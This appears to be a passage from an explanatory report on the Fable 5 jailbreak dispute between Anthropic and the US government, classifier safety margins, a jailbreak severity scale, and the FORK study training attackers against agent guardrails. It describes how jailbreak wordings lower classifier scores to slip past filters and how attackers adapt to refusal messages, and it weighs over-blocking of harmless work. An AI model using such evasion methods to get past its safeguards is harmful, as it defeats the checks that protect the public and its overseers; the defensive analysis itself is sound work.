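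According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using both models. The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. The first covered only Mythos 5 and a list of named organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the June 12 controls were "withdrawn" for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that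 the department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, which include reporting malicious activity to the government.

#### What remains in dispute

The main disagreement is over how much the jailbreak helped an attacker. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said it gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

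In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputes the severity, saying that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. Both sides could be right, since an adversary could probably have repeated the bypass but might have gained nothing that other models didn't already offer.

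Accounts also differ on how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and did not explain the threat.

It's also unclear what prompted the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said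 it had not gone through an interagency review. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules may not cover models that people use remotely.

#### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris had argued any attempt at a fix would only weaken the model for defenders. She was right at least that a fix would make the model less useful to them. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a different one.

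Anthropic's August biology update loosened the filters, cutting fallbacks to the weaker Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, so questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design continue to go to Opus 5.

### Choosing a safety margin

Both changes affected what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the set of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For a single classifier, a wider margin means a lower blocking threshold.

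Suppose the invented service, with a million exchanges a day of which 100 are harmful, can choose between three thresholds.

| Margin | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 85 | 500 | |
| Wide | 95 | 5,000 | 450 |
| Very wide | 98 | 30,000 | About 8,300 |

The operator should choose the wide margin if missing one harmful exchange is as bad as wrongly blocking 1,000 harmless ones, and the very wide margin if it is as bad as wrongly blocking 10,000. For a single request, a ratio of 1,000 means blocking anything with more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful. The operator does this knowing that nearly all requests close to that threshold are harmless.

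The better choice of margin also depends on how common harmful exchanges are. If only 10 exchanges a day were harmful, the wide margin would block 4,500 extra harmless exchanges for each extra harmful one it caught, and the narrow margin would be better at a ratio of 1,000. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model lets the operator use a wider margin, because each mistaken block then does less harm.

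A margin also protects against minor jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones normally score at least 60. An attacker finds a wording that lowers every score by 15 points. With a threshold of 55, a dangerous request that used to score 60 now scores 45 and gets through. With a threshold of 40, the classifier still blocks it, and the wording lets through only requests that used to score between 40 and 55, which were probably harmless. Anthropic classifies the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor in this sense. The margin would not protect against a wording that lowers scores by 50 points.

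An operator can change a threshold quickly, but this reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Retraining takes longer but can reduce both. Anthropic launched Fable with its very broad biology filter because waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and most of the burden of that choice fell on biologists.

### Matching the speed of response to severity

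When the Amazon finding reached the government, there was no agreed way to rate its severity. Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

A jailbreak's level is based on the sum of its scores for the four qualities mentioned earlier: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. If it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other qualities. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

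Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by about the same amount. If one extra point for any quality makes a jailbreak about three times as dangerous, an extra point for each of two qualities makes it about nine times as dangerous.

The capability score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been rated severe, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

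By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably score at or near zero for capability. Officials evidently saw more danger in it. With the scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed about what an attacker gained. They would still have needed someone independent to test other models on the same task, because a company that rates jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores.

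The scale may become an industry standard in some form. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the one for ordinary software vulnerabilities. The proposed system also covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

#### How fast to act

Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The draft severity scale sets no deadlines for the lower levels.

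The deadline for repairing a jailbreak should depend heavily on how easily it spreads. If one person uses a jailbreak once a day and tells nobody, repairing it in 7 days instead of 14 prevents half of the uses. If the number of users doubles every day, people use it 16,383 times in 14 days but only 127 times in the first 7, so the earlier repair prevents more than 99% of the uses.

Fast repairs tend to be crude, and their false alarms accumulate until a better classifier is ready. Suppose a broad emergency block would wrongly stop 5,000 harmless requests a day. That is 2,500 harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented if the jailbreak produces two harmful answers a day, but only 100 if it produces 50. At the earlier ratio of 1,000 harmless requests per harmful answer prevented, the operator should use the block only in the second case.

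An operator could turn this into a schedule set before any jailbreak arrives. The times below are illustrations.

| Level | First step | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None | Add the jailbreak to the stored tests |
| CJS-1 | None | Next scheduled retraining |
| CJS-2 | Watch for the technique in live traffic | Within weeks |
| CJS-3 | Widen the margin in the affected subject within a day | Within two weeks |
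| CJS-4 | Block the subject or suspend the feature within hours | Before restoring access |

An operator with a schedule like this can tell a government what it will do and by when, which might have helped Anthropic on June 12. The schedule also protects honest users from a rushed, broad block every time someone posts a minor jailbreak.

### Training guardrails and attackers against each other

An operator can look for the next weakness before outsiders find it. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail and an attacker against each other, so that each kept adapting to the other. The guardrail checks every action an AI agent proposes and writes a message when it refuses one. The attacker reads those messages and tries again, up to five times per goal.

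After each round, a language model reviews what succeeded and failed and updates a written set of lessons for the attacker and the guardrail in turn. Neither model's weights change. Each exercise pairs a harmful goal with a legitimate one in the same setting, so a guardrail that refuses everything scores badly. For example, an honest user might want to raise a rent payment while an attacker tries to redirect it to another account.

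Attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the first guardrail, averaged over all versions of the attacker. One update cut this to 36.5% and a second to 32.7%. Two further updates brought no improvement, with the average staying between 32.7% and 37.5%. With no attacker present, the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed between 81.5% and 85.6%, so the guardrail had not simply become stricter.

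Each new attacker raised the success rate against the guardrail it faced, from 35.9% to 37.5% in one round, from 31.2% to 35.9% in the next, and from 37.5% to 39.1% in the last. With only 65 pairs of goals, each pair accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, so the gains amount to one, three and one extra successes. These are too few to show a reliable trend, and all of these results come from the same pairs that the researchers used for training.

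Man and colleagues deployed the version of their guardrail from the second update because later versions were slightly worse. An operator should likewise keep old versions of its filters and compare them with the newest before each release. It should also keep old attacks. Man and colleagues trained against opponents from all earlier rounds, favouring those that exposed current weaknesses. Attacks on new tasks then succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 36.2% when they trained only against the latest opponent and 35.8% when they trained against an attacker that never improved. Each figure comes from a single training run.

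The experiment also helps with the earlier problem of what to tell users after a refusal. On the same new tasks, an untrained guardrail let through 39.3% of attacks when it explained its refusals and 30.3% when it gave a fixed refusal. After training, the guardrail that gave explanations let through 31.1%, and the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks under attack was 9.8 percentage points higher than with the fixed refusal. After training, its messages identified a mistake the user could check, such as the wrong payment number, without revealing what would have satisfied the guardrail.

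Those results depend on the guardrail having a trusted copy of the honest user's request. In a chatbot jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so no such copy exists. In three sets of jailbreak tests, between 7% and 35% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the test and the models.

### Signals that should trigger a change

A confirmed jailbreak is the clearest signal that the filters need adjusting, and the operator should respond according to its severity. The operator should also search stored conversations for earlier uses, because a jailbreak that attackers are already using is more urgent than one that only a researcher knows. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so a search of those records can't find older uses.

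A random audit can reveal weaknesses that nobody has reported. In the invented service, about 14.5 harmful exchanges get through each day. If a slower check examined a random 10,000 of each day's passed exchanges and recognized every harmful one, it would find about one a week. It would find four or more by chance in only about one week a year, so that count could trigger an investigation. If a new jailbreak let five times as many harmful exchanges through, the audit would find at least four in about 75% of weeks. A smaller increase could go unnoticed for months.

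A sudden fall in blocks deserves as much attention as a rise, because attackers may have given up or may have found a way through the filters. The operator can investigate by rerunning its stored attacks and checking whether the accounts that used to trigger blocks have become inactive or are now getting answers.

Changes outside the service can also justify a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 finding that criminal groups and hacktivists now run AI-driven attacks like those the company had earlier linked to a state-sponsored group. If more of the traffic is harmful, a wider margin wrongly blocks fewer harmless exchanges for each additional harmful one it catches. A more capable model or a new feature can also justify a wider margin, because a missed exchange may then do more harm.

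Other signals are reasons to loosen the filters. Appeals that reviewers keep upholding, or fallbacks concentrated in one profession, suggest that the margin covers work it doesn't need to. Another reason to loosen a filter is that freely available models can now do what it blocks, since the block then still inconveniences honest users but keeps little from attackers.
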